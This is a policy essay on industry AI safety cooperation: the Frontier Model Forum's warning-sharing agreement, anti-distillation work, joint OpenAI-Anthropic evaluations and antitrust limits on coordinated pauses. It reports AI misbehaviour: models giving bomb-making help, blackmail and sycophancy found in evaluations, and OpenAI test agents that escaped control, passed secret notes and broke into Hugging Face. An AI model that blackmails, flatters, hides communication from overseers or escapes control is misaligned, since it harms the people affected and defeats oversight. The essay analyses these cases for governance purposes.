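On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all of its members had signed an agreement to exchange warnings, which is the kind of safety agreement companies have the least reason to cheat on. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers. The agreement is the best evidence so far of how the Forum performs as a host, though nearly all of that evidence comes from the Forum itself.

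### The terms of the agreement

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members share three kinds of information:

1. vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting a model's training data;
2. threats, meaning attempts to get into a frontier model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and the technical traces they leave;
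3. "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Forum deliberately kept the agreement's scope narrow, leaving more ordinary AI problems to other channels. The published categories also exclude training plans, release dates and any decision to go ahead despite a bad test result. A member might therefore learn that a rival's model is good at designing pathogens without learning when the rival plans to release it.

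A company that receives an item may use it only for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026. The company can turn a rival's jailbreak into a test, write a rule to detect the same attack, or generate training data that closes the same gap in its own model. Making a product more attractive to customers is not on the list. The restrictions should help under competition law, since the hardwood and maple flooring cases depended on what the members of an association exchanged and what they did with it. But the restrictions are hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how a rival's safeguards failed may also learn something about how the rival built the model, and can't forget it when working on something else.

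The Forum has described only in outline how information passes from one company to another. Around the time of the announcement, it was trying out early briefings. It helped Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies when Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks and OpenAI was publishing reports on people who misused its models. Since then, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum has built "legal and technical infrastructure" that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law.

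The full text of the agreement is not public. The Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing* gives the three categories and links to later announcements. Outsiders can't check whether a member ever has to share anything, how quickly, or with how many of the others. They also can't tell whether lawyers screen each item, whether the sender can remain anonymous, or what happens to a company that misuses what it receives. The Forum calls the arrangement voluntary, and its executive director has called it a "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the membership contract. If so, a company could perhaps stop sharing and remain a member.

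### What the Forum reports about its results

The Forum has described its results three times, in the February update, in the May paper, and in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 4 June 2026. The table separates the Forum's claims from what it has published to support them.

| Claim | Published support | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
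| All six members have signed | The 2025 announcement, repeated to Congress | The text |
| Members have shared information of the kinds covered | General examples, such as collections of jailbreaks | How many items, from which companies, and how fast |
| Sharing has led to "concrete" improvements at member firms | None beyond the statement | Any particular improvement |
| The Forum has used shared information to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses | A description, and a promise of more detail later in 2026 | The guidance and data |
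| Safeguards protect trade secrets and ensure antitrust compliance | The categories and the list of permitted uses | Who applies the safeguards, and whether an outsider has reviewed them |

None of these documents gives a figure for how much the members have shared. The one large number in the testimony, more than $10 million, refers to research funding. All three accounts come from the Forum, and Meserole cites the February update for details, so they don't independently confirm one another. The members have probably shared something, since six large companies could easily contradict a false claim made to Congress in their name. But every sentence in the documents would be true even if the members had only a few useful exchanges a year.

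The Forum has good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but much less reason to withhold how many companies contributed in a given year or how long a fix typically took after a warning, since neither figure would help an attacker. A simple count of items shared would be a poor measure, and Meserole told the subcommittee that such channels should focus on useful signals rather than volume. Figures on contributors would at least show whether all six firms share information or whether one or two supply most of it while the others only receive it.

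Meserole's testimony also contains some evidence against the Forum's success. He argued that nobody should have been surprised by the newest models' hacking abilities. Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of the year, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93. Yet officials were surprised, and Meserole said that policymakers knew relatively little about the trend. The Forum's founders had asked it to build channels to governments as well as between companies, but the 2025 agreement covers only the members, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it might share with governments.

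He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public. This request is in some tension with the February claim to ensure antitrust compliance. Most likely, the Forum's lawyers are confident about the narrow exchanges they have approved and less confident about anything beyond them. Federal policy since 2014 has treated well-designed sharing of technical cyber-threat data as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, but much of a frontier developer's safety work falls outside that policy.

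In the May paper, the Forum asked governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger a legal duty to report an incident, because companies would then share less. It also asked for narrow definitions of a reportable incident and enough time to investigate before a report is due. These requests are reasonable, but they would also suit companies that prefer to tell regulators less. If public reporting stays narrow because private channels catch the smaller problems, outsiders need a way to know whether those channels work.

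### The model-copying case, April 2026

Distillation means training a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap and efficient way to transfer skills, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Meserole was concerned about outsiders distilling models on an industrial scale, in violation of the teacher model's terms of service. Google and OpenAI raised the problem publicly on 12 February 2026. Anthropic did so on 23 February, the date of the Forum's paper.

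News emerged on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributed this to people familiar with the matter. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), described it as a plan that the companies had announced, and added that they would report Chinese attempts publicly. FDD may have mistaken a leak for an announcement, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists no news items from April.

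This is the only operational use of the agreement that outsiders have reported in any detail. Cooperation makes sense here because a copier blocked by one company can move on to the next, so each company gains from knowing what the others have seen. There is also a safety argument. Meserole explained that the student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards, and if its developer releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. He also said that state-linked hackers could use such models against the United States.

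But the three companies would have wanted to stop the copying even if the copies had been safe, because the copies compete with the originals. A company gives up almost nothing by warning its rivals about a copier, so it has little of the usual temptation to leave precautions to the others. The case is therefore good evidence that the Forum can carry sensitive information between fierce competitors when all of them want it to, but it provides very little evidence about whether a company would use the same channel to admit a dangerous flaw in a model it is about to launch.

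A harder test came two months later, when Amazon discovered a possible flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5. Both companies had signed the agreement, and its first category covers such a finding. But the agreement's published restrictions concern information a company receives, and Amazon had made the discovery itself, so the agreement may not have prevented Amazon from also taking the matter to officials.

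The copying case also shows the limits of what an industry body can do without public powers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient. Large-scale distillation still takes a great deal of computing power, so export controls on chips could limit it. The Forum's members can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but only a government can restrict the sale of chips. Meserole asked for legal guidance on distillation in particular, which suggests that even this popular form of cooperation made the companies' lawyers nervous.

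### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and early July 2025, three months after the Forum's agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models by direct arrangement. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's account of the exercise, thanks three people at OpenAI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent testing group, for facilitating it. The acknowledgements do not mention the Forum.

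Each company ran its own internal tests through the other's public API, and each relaxed some of its outer safety filters to allow the tests. Anthropic examined four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly to see whether they would take harmful actions. A version of Claude played the user in long invented scenarios, and another copy of Claude scored the results, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. For misuse, Anthropic averaged the scores over about 1,250 conversations.

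Bowman and colleagues found that no model from either company was badly misaligned, meaning set on goals its developers did not intend. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with tasks such as planning a terrorist attack or making a bomb, usually after a simple, direct request. The reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better on most tests, though it resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of trials in one adapted scenario. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and some came to encourage users who seemed delusional.

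OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were very good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, and they matched o3's perfect score on one test of guarding a password. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which reduced errors but also made them less useful.

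Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. The software also couldn't handle OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, o3-pro, and the testers had no access to the models' private reasoning. By the time the companies published their findings on 27 August, both had released newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1.

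Still, the public learned far more from this one exercise than from everything the Forum has published about its agreement. Readers can see which models did badly, on which tests and by roughly how much, and each company let a rival publish embarrassing results about its products. The two companies exchanged their findings before publishing to reduce misunderstandings, so the exercise needed only a little trust and some good organisation.

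It is less certain whether the method can spread to six companies or be repeated for every new model. Bowman and colleagues expected such coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work, because they take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. They thought it more practical to publish the tests for anyone to use. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing software and saw a particular role for independent evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI. The Forum could also provide common software, so that each pair of companies wouldn't have to start from scratch. But it would be a less convincing judge of the results than an independent evaluator, because the companies being tested pay for it.

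### The technical reports

The Forum's other main product is written guidance. By 10 September 2026 it had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports:

| Technical report | Date |
|---|---|
| *Frontier Capability Assessments* | 22 April 2025 |
| *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* | 18 June 2025 |
| *Frontier Mitigations* | 30 June 2025 |
| *Third-Party Assessments* | 4 August 2025 |
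| *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* | 13 February 2026 |

Together these cover most of what a safety framework needs: how to test a model, where to set a limit, what to do when a model reaches it, and whom to ask for a second opinion. But a report on thresholds becomes a standard only when companies adopt the same threshold, and the Forum's published membership conditions do not require members to follow its guidance. The briefs' titles are suitably modest, with eight of the 18 including the word "preliminary", "emerging" or "early".

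The companies' own frameworks suggest that their practices differ and that they follow no common rule. Stelling and colleagues gave the members uneven scores in 2025, and the practice of measuring risk against competitors' models is hard to reconcile with a fixed shared limit. Some of the frameworks were older than the reports, so the comparison can't rule out that the reports influenced the companies later. Zhu traced a weakening between versions of the frameworks, which is not encouraging, though he did not set out to measure the Forum's effect.

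The members have agreed on definitions in one place, the information-sharing agreement. All six accept its three categories of reportable information and, apparently, its list of permitted uses. This was much easier than agreeing on a threshold, because a shared definition of "vulnerability" does not delay anyone's product.

The Forum may influence real standards mainly through other bodies. It has sent comments to NIST and its AI testers on subjects such as misuse risk and the security of AI agents. In his testimony, Meserole cited INCITS 594, a draft American standard on managing the distinctive risks of frontier AI. INCITS is an open standards organisation for information technology. This division of labour is sensible because the Forum's members know the subject, and an open organisation can offer the balance of interests that Congress requires before it protects standards work. The draft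 could turn the companies' shared knowledge into a standard that a law or contract can refer to, though outsiders will also have a say in what it requires.

### After the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had found a breach of its own network but apparently did not know until that disclosure that the agents had reached another company. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which said it would publish a report once its review was complete.

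The Forum had no visible part in what followed. By 29 July OpenAI was working with CrowdStrike, a security company, and with METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems (OpenAI, 2026). It shared what it had learned on its blog and at Black Hat, a security conference, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI and the two research groups published their reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 10 September the Forum's list of publications included nothing about the break-in. Its only paper since the disclosure, published on 31 July, was about AI agents and biological tools.

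The Forum may have acted despite this silence. The agreement's third category names autonomy as an example, so OpenAI could have briefed the other members in confidence. The Forum also had not promised to manage emergencies. Its May paper left the response to an incident mainly to the affected developer, with help from security contractors and, in serious cases, the government.

The Forum is harder to excuse if it heard nothing beforehand. The same May paper recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and warning signs that are too minor for a formal report. Fortune's August account describes OpenAI's agents passing secret notes to one another for months before the attack. If OpenAI noticed the notes and warned the other members, the agreement worked as intended, even though it did not prevent the break-in. If OpenAI noticed and kept quiet, the other members had no way to find out under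 a voluntary agreement. No public information shows whether OpenAI noticed the notes in time or, if it did, whether it warned the others.

When Hugging Face's staff began analysing the attack, they gave the records to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese developer. OpenAI had started a programme in February to give trusted security specialists wider access, but a victim in the middle of an attack has little time to apply to several companies. The Forum could help by keeping a shared list of approved investigators to whom all its members would give access within hours. However, Hugging Face is not a member, and the Forum's plan to extend sharing beyond its members begins with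 other frontier developers.

Meserole told Congress in June that building on existing channels would be faster than setting up new institutions. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing safety with one another directly and planning a new standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. All three helped found the Forum, so they presumably wanted something it did not provide.

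## The dispute over whether antitrust law blocks safety cooperation, 2021 to November 2026

Scholars had been discussing antitrust limits on AI safety cooperation for five years when Chris Meserole asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance in June 2026. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield published one of the first detailed analyses in 2021. They looked mainly at European law and concluded that some of the cooperation AI researchers were recommending could conflict with the ban on anticompetitive agreements. Alaga and Schuett proposed coordinated pausing in 2023 and named antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to it.

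By 2024 writers were asking for official reassurance. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argued that American enforcers should tell companies that cooperation on safety was lawful and expected. The article relied on *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), in which the Supreme Court warned that managers who can't tell where criminal liability begins may avoid useful conduct that is lawful but close to the line. Five months after the article appeared, the enforcers withdrew their existing general guidance.

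### The withdrawn guidelines and the search for new ones

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided that their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors were no longer reliable, because case law, business strategy and computing had changed. They offered no replacement. Two FTC commissioners dissented. One of them, Melissa Holyoak, warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark", according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The other, Andrew Ferguson, later became the FTC's chairman, which made a replacement more likely.

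Felstead doubts that either safe harbour in the old guidelines would have helped frontier developers. One covered groups with up to 20 per cent of a market, and the other covered joint research that faced at least three independent rivals doing comparable work. Two labs testing each other's models might have qualified under the second, since more than three other companies do similar research, but the Forum's six members together probably would not have.

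More usefully, the agencies also said in the guidelines that they would apply the rule of reason to any restriction reasonably necessary to joint work that made competitors more efficient, even if courts might otherwise condemn that type of restriction per se.

In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said replacing the guidelines was "key to promoting certainty", according to Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations*. The FTC suggested joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing as subjects, but not AI safety. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others asked for guidance on AI safety anyway, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports.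 The agencies originally set a deadline of 24 April for comments, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, and stopped accepting them in May.

The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new version should cover. In September Stanley Woodward, by then in charge of the Antitrust Division, said that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting, and the department was considering guidance on AI safety, according to Mondaq. In November the Chamber asked its experts about AI safety, and most opposed an exemption but still wanted guidance, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Neither agency appears to have published a draft by then.

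### Warnings, tests and standards

Someone suing over an exchange of warnings would have to argue that the labs learned enough about one another to compete less hard. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the labs could argue that a model that resists attack is a better product, which is a benefit competition law recognises. In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing information about cyber threats is highly unlikely to reduce competition, because the information is usually very technical and quite unlike prices or business plans. Brookings argued that the same holds for AI. The risk is low as long as nobody adds a release date or a price to the warning.

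The risk rises if the labs also agree on what to do about a warning. Think-tank researchers have suggested that labs fight distillation by sharing details of suspicious accounts, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and coded versions of prompts. Each lab can then decide for itself whether to close an account. If they all agree to refuse a customer, a plaintiff could call it a boycott, which courts sometimes condemn per se. The sharing itself has a favourable precedent from 1925, when the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to warn one another about contractors who were cheating them, partly because each maker remained free to act as it liked.

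**Testing one another's models** gives a plaintiff a stronger case. Felstead points out that a lab with access to a rival's unreleased model may be able to infer commercially sensitive information from it. A tester who knows that the rival's model is weak at programming, for instance, could advise their own company that it need not hurry to release a better one. A court would still apply the rule of reason, as the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires when the labs have a written contract. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover the joint design of red-teaming methods and the exchange of technical benchmarks. He considers it possible, perhaps likely, that most safety collaboration would survive a challenge.

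The antitrust risk comes mainly from side agreements. Two labs that work closely together might decide that one should serve businesses and the other consumers, which is market allocation. They might agree not to undercut each other's prices so that both can pay for safety research, which is price-fixing. Both are per se offences, whatever the motive. The testing itself carries a low risk for released models and a moderate risk for unreleased ones. Labs could reduce the risk for unreleased models by using testers who have no part in product decisions.

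An excluded rival could argue that the leading labs had set a common standard or risk threshold to keep its model off the market. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps to set the threshold for a shared test can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The article also cites an April 2026 ProMarket analysis of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws with its Mythos model. Members get access to a model that nobody else can use, and the analysis argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1. This theory is untested, and a company may normally choose whom to supply, but it shows how a firm left out of a security measure could see it as anticompetitive.

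A customer might complain instead that the labs had agreed to be no safer than the standard requires. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for a similar agreement. They and Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the cartel, had discussed diesel exhaust-cleaning technology and agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. An AI safety standard should therefore set a minimum and leave every lab free to exceed it.

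Under competition law, a standard's benefits count if it helps buyers compare products. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a standard developed through an open process, and the legal risk is moderate. But if the labs promise one another to hold back any model that fails the standard, it begins to limit output, and the legal risk becomes much higher.

### A coordinated pause

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute, the Anthropic Institute, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Later that month, Felstead examined whether American law would let developers agree to do this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). He concluded that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an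 agreement.

A lab can lawfully pause alone, but that would achieve little. Anthropic observed that a lone pause would change which lab leads without creating the wider deliberation it considers missing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

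**Would there be an agreement?** Anthropic says a credible pause requires several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Each must be able to verify that the others have stopped, and everyone must know what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Commitments, verification and penalties for cheating solve the problem in the first section's payoff table because they deter breaches. They would also give a plaintiff written proof that competitors agreed to restrict output and how they would enforce the agreement, and Felstead notes that the clauses that make a pause work are the ones that make it look most like a cartel.

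Separate contracts with a common auditor only partly avoid this. Each lab would sign only with the auditor but would know that the others had signed the same terms, much as the film distributors knew in *Interstate Circuit*. One firm's failed test could also suppress another firm's output. Felstead thinks the arrangement is more defensible if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion. He asks, but does not settle, whether such an auditor could count as a standards organisation, which would guarantee the rule of reason for its standards work. Even if it did, the labs would gain little, because the 2004 amendment protects the organisation and not the companies that take part.

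An older promise in OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it could hardly assist the rival without the rival's consent, and the charter leaves the details to be worked out between them case by case. Felstead thinks the resulting deal might be an illegal agreement to restrict output, although the charter is so vague about what would trigger the promise that such a deal may never be made.

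Agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se, but the labs could argue for an exception on two grounds from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The first is that a court may hesitate to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar type of arrangement. This argument is plausible because no American court has judged a pause that starts when a model fails a safety test, though a plaintiff would reply that courts have plenty of experience with competitors who agree to make less of something. The second is that a court may hesitate to apply the rule in an industry that can't offer its product at all without some restraint. This argument is weaker because the labs can produce models without pausing together.

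Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to count safety as a benefit, because the Supreme Court refused in *Professional Engineers* to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The argument is morally strong but legally awkward, because badly designed structures also put bystanders at risk in *Professional Engineers*, and the Court still considered only effects on competition.

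The labs would do better to argue that a pause improves what customers can buy, for example by letting developers fix a flaw that would otherwise make businesses afraid to use any advanced model. That argument works best for the lab whose model failed, because it is harder to explain why a rival whose model has not failed should stop too. The plaintiff would also propose less restrictive alternatives, such as having every lab submit to the same test and stop only if its own model fails. A pause of a few weeks that covered only models with a specified dangerous ability would be easier to defend than an open-ended halt to all training.

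An agreement to delay a release can restrict output even if it isn't called a pause. Just Security describes two smaller delays that labs might want to coordinate. Several companies might be willing to give the US government more than the executive order's 30 days to examine a new model, but only if their rivals did the same. They might also agree to restrict new models to trusted partners for a time so that Chinese developers couldn't distil them. One lab can't achieve this alone if a rival sells a comparable model to anyone who wants it. Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Just Security accepts that a coordinated restriction on access could be a per se offence.

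The pause is therefore by far the riskiest of the four agreements. If labs in several countries joined, European law would add to the risk, because it also treats limits on output severely.

### What a lawsuit could cost

Suppose several labs jointly delay their next models, and a court finds that the delay kept the price of their existing models too high, with one million subscribers each overpaying by 10 dollars a month for a year.

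- The subscribers' actual loss is 1,000,000 × $10 × 12, or $120 million.
- The court trebles this to $360 million and adds the subscribers' legal fees.
- Where a notification under the 1984 Act limits damages, the figure falls back to $120 million, plus interest, costs and fees.

If one lab settled early for $40 million, the others would still owe $320 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of them. This pressures each defendant to settle before the others.

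The reduction for notification would not apply in this case, however, because the 1984 Act excludes agreements that restrict what the parties sell. A notified project to build safety tests together would qualify, but it has less need of the protection because it is much less likely to lead to overcharges.

The subscribers would struggle to prove their case, since they would have to show what an unreleased model would have cost and how much it would have lowered the price of the old one. But a general counsel has to consider years of litigation even if the company is likely to win, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal enforcers decide not to. In the third quarter of 2026, a lawsuit did accuse leading developers of coordinating to slow AI development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

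### Has the law actually stopped anything?

The two sides disagree less about the law than about the companies' motives. Felstead thinks legal uncertainty is a serious obstacle but that most safety cooperation is probably lawful. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues from a law firm's perspective that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said in September 2026 that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

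Commentators disagree about why more of this lawful cooperation isn't happening. Just Security attributes it mainly to caution in companies' legal departments. Researchers may need to call a counterpart at another lab within hours, but a lawyer needs time to study the facts, and busy researchers don't bother to ask. Small companies with few lawyers have an even harder time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts thought the major developers had already shown that they do not act on safety incentives, and wanted regulation in advance instead of an exemption.

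There is some evidence that antitrust caution has limited cooperation, though it is thinner than the number of articles suggests:

- OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all asked for government action and suggested that antitrust concerns stand in the way. They are interested parties, and clearer protection would cost them nothing.
- Employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers in off-the-record meetings, according to Just Security. Nobody outside those meetings can check what they said.
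- ICLE cites the restriction of the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic to released models, but it relies on Felstead's guess about the reason.
- In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another about distillation.
- Meserole told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it.

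Meserole's testimony is the best of this evidence because he told Congress specifically that a discussion had not taken place. It is also more believable because the labs lose money when somebody copies their models, so a lack of interest in cooperating can't explain their silence. Their caution had some basis, since a joint plan to cut off certain customers could look like a boycott. But Meserole was asking for clearer rules at the time, and he did not describe a plan that the members had drawn up and then abandoned.

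No public source names a safety project that a lab dropped because of antitrust advice. ICLE argues that the harm leaves few traces because it consists of collaborations that never happen. This is true, but there would also be few traces if the companies had never wanted to collaborate. Just Security itself acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. The evidence shows that legal caution has narrowed some conversations, but it can't show how much more the labs would do without that caution, particularly about a pause, which would also go against their commercial interests.

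A lab could strengthen its case by describing a proposed collaboration to the Justice Department and asking for an answer. In 2025, Felstead saw no legal barrier to such a request and assumed no lab had made one. He suggested that the labs feared an unclear reply, which might leave them worse off and invite an investigation.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Speed | Scope | Protection | Risk of abuse |
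|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Months, once the agencies decide to act | Any cooperation, though courts need not follow it | Only against the two federal agencies | Low, since they can still sue over a bad agreement |
| Business review letter | Often months | One proposed arrangement | A statement of the Justice Department's present intentions | Low, since officials see the plan first |
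| Notification under the 1984 Act | A filing within 90 days of the contract | Joint research and testing, but not limits on output | Single instead of triple damages | Low |
| Statutory safe harbour | Uncertain, since Congress must pass it | Whatever Congress chooses, possibly including delays | A full defence if the companies meet the conditions | Depends on the conditions, and is highest for delays |
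| Voluntary agreement under section 708 | About five months in the 2020 pandemic | Cooperation for national defence, including limits on output | A full defence for companies that comply | Low for secret collusion, higher for political favouritism |

Agency guidance has worked reasonably well in other fields. The agencies' 2014 cybersecurity statement addressed the same complaint, that lawyers were advising companies not to share information. Pillsbury cites a joint statement during the COVID-19 pandemic as another example of guidance aimed at one urgent problem. A similar statement on AI could settle many questions about joint testing and sharing information on flaws and threats. Felstead also wants new guidelines to describe when a pause would come under the rule of reason. Those would help less, because a subscriber could still ask a court to find the pause illegal per se. Mondaq notes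 that courts may find guidance persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

**Business review letters** allow more detail. The Justice Department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable reply states only its present intention. The main complaint is delay, and one of the Chamber's experts has asked for faster answers. In March 2020 the agencies promised to aim to answer requests about pandemic health and safety within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make a similar promise for AI without legislation.

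**Notification** suits planned research better than emergencies. According to Just Security, it will generally be unavailable for AI security work because the Act protects people who make or perform a contract, and researchers with an urgent warning don't have time to write one. A standing contract signed in advance would answer much of this objection. Felstead has also proposed amending the Act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

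The most developed statutory safe harbour is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Members of both parties also introduced it in the House, where it had nine cosponsors according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security's account of the bill is favourable, but its writers had developed an earlier proposal and their institute advised the sponsors, so they are also defending their own work.

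The bill would cover six kinds of risk: theft or dangerous use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; serious damage to critical infrastructure; loss of human control; AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers; and unauthorised access. Companies could exchange information and help one another with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models, provided they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go.

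The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. If a court took the wording literally, even the cooperation that the bill's supporters most want might fail this test, because a lab that warns others about Chinese copying of its models protects its own revenue as well as national security.

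The protection for joint delays is also unusually broad. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers might not learn of it until they sued. The bill states that its information-sharing clause does not permit price-fixing, market allocation or boycotts, but it includes no such statement for the clause on delays. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall, perhaps by letting a less careful developer catch up. An expiry date and a published summary would reduce the scope for abuse without revealing anything dangerous.

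The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed 20 months after the agencies' cybersecurity statement. That law has proved hard to keep in force. In February 2026 Congress extended it only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A lab might hesitate to set up a permanent information exchange if its legal protection could lapse in the next budget dispute.

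Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already allows what the bill would permit, but under the much closer official supervision described earlier. In 2020 the government's agreement with companies on medical supplies took effect about five months after the President declared a national emergency. Although that is fast for an antitrust exemption, it is slow for a lab that wants to pause this week. The companies can't start the process themselves, and an administration that opposed slowing down would have no reason to start it.

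Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring labs to stop at specified danger thresholds, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its rivals. He also thinks this solution is the least likely in the near term. None of these American measures would change European law, so labs that agreed to delay a model worldwide would still have to justify the agreement to the European Commission.

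## Plans for a self-regulator modelled on FINRA, July to December 2026

A self-regulator under federal supervision would spare frontier developers many of these antitrust worries, because a public agency would approve the rules they wrote together. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. By September the plan no longer included the public agency, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead with the self-regulator.

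### How FINRA works

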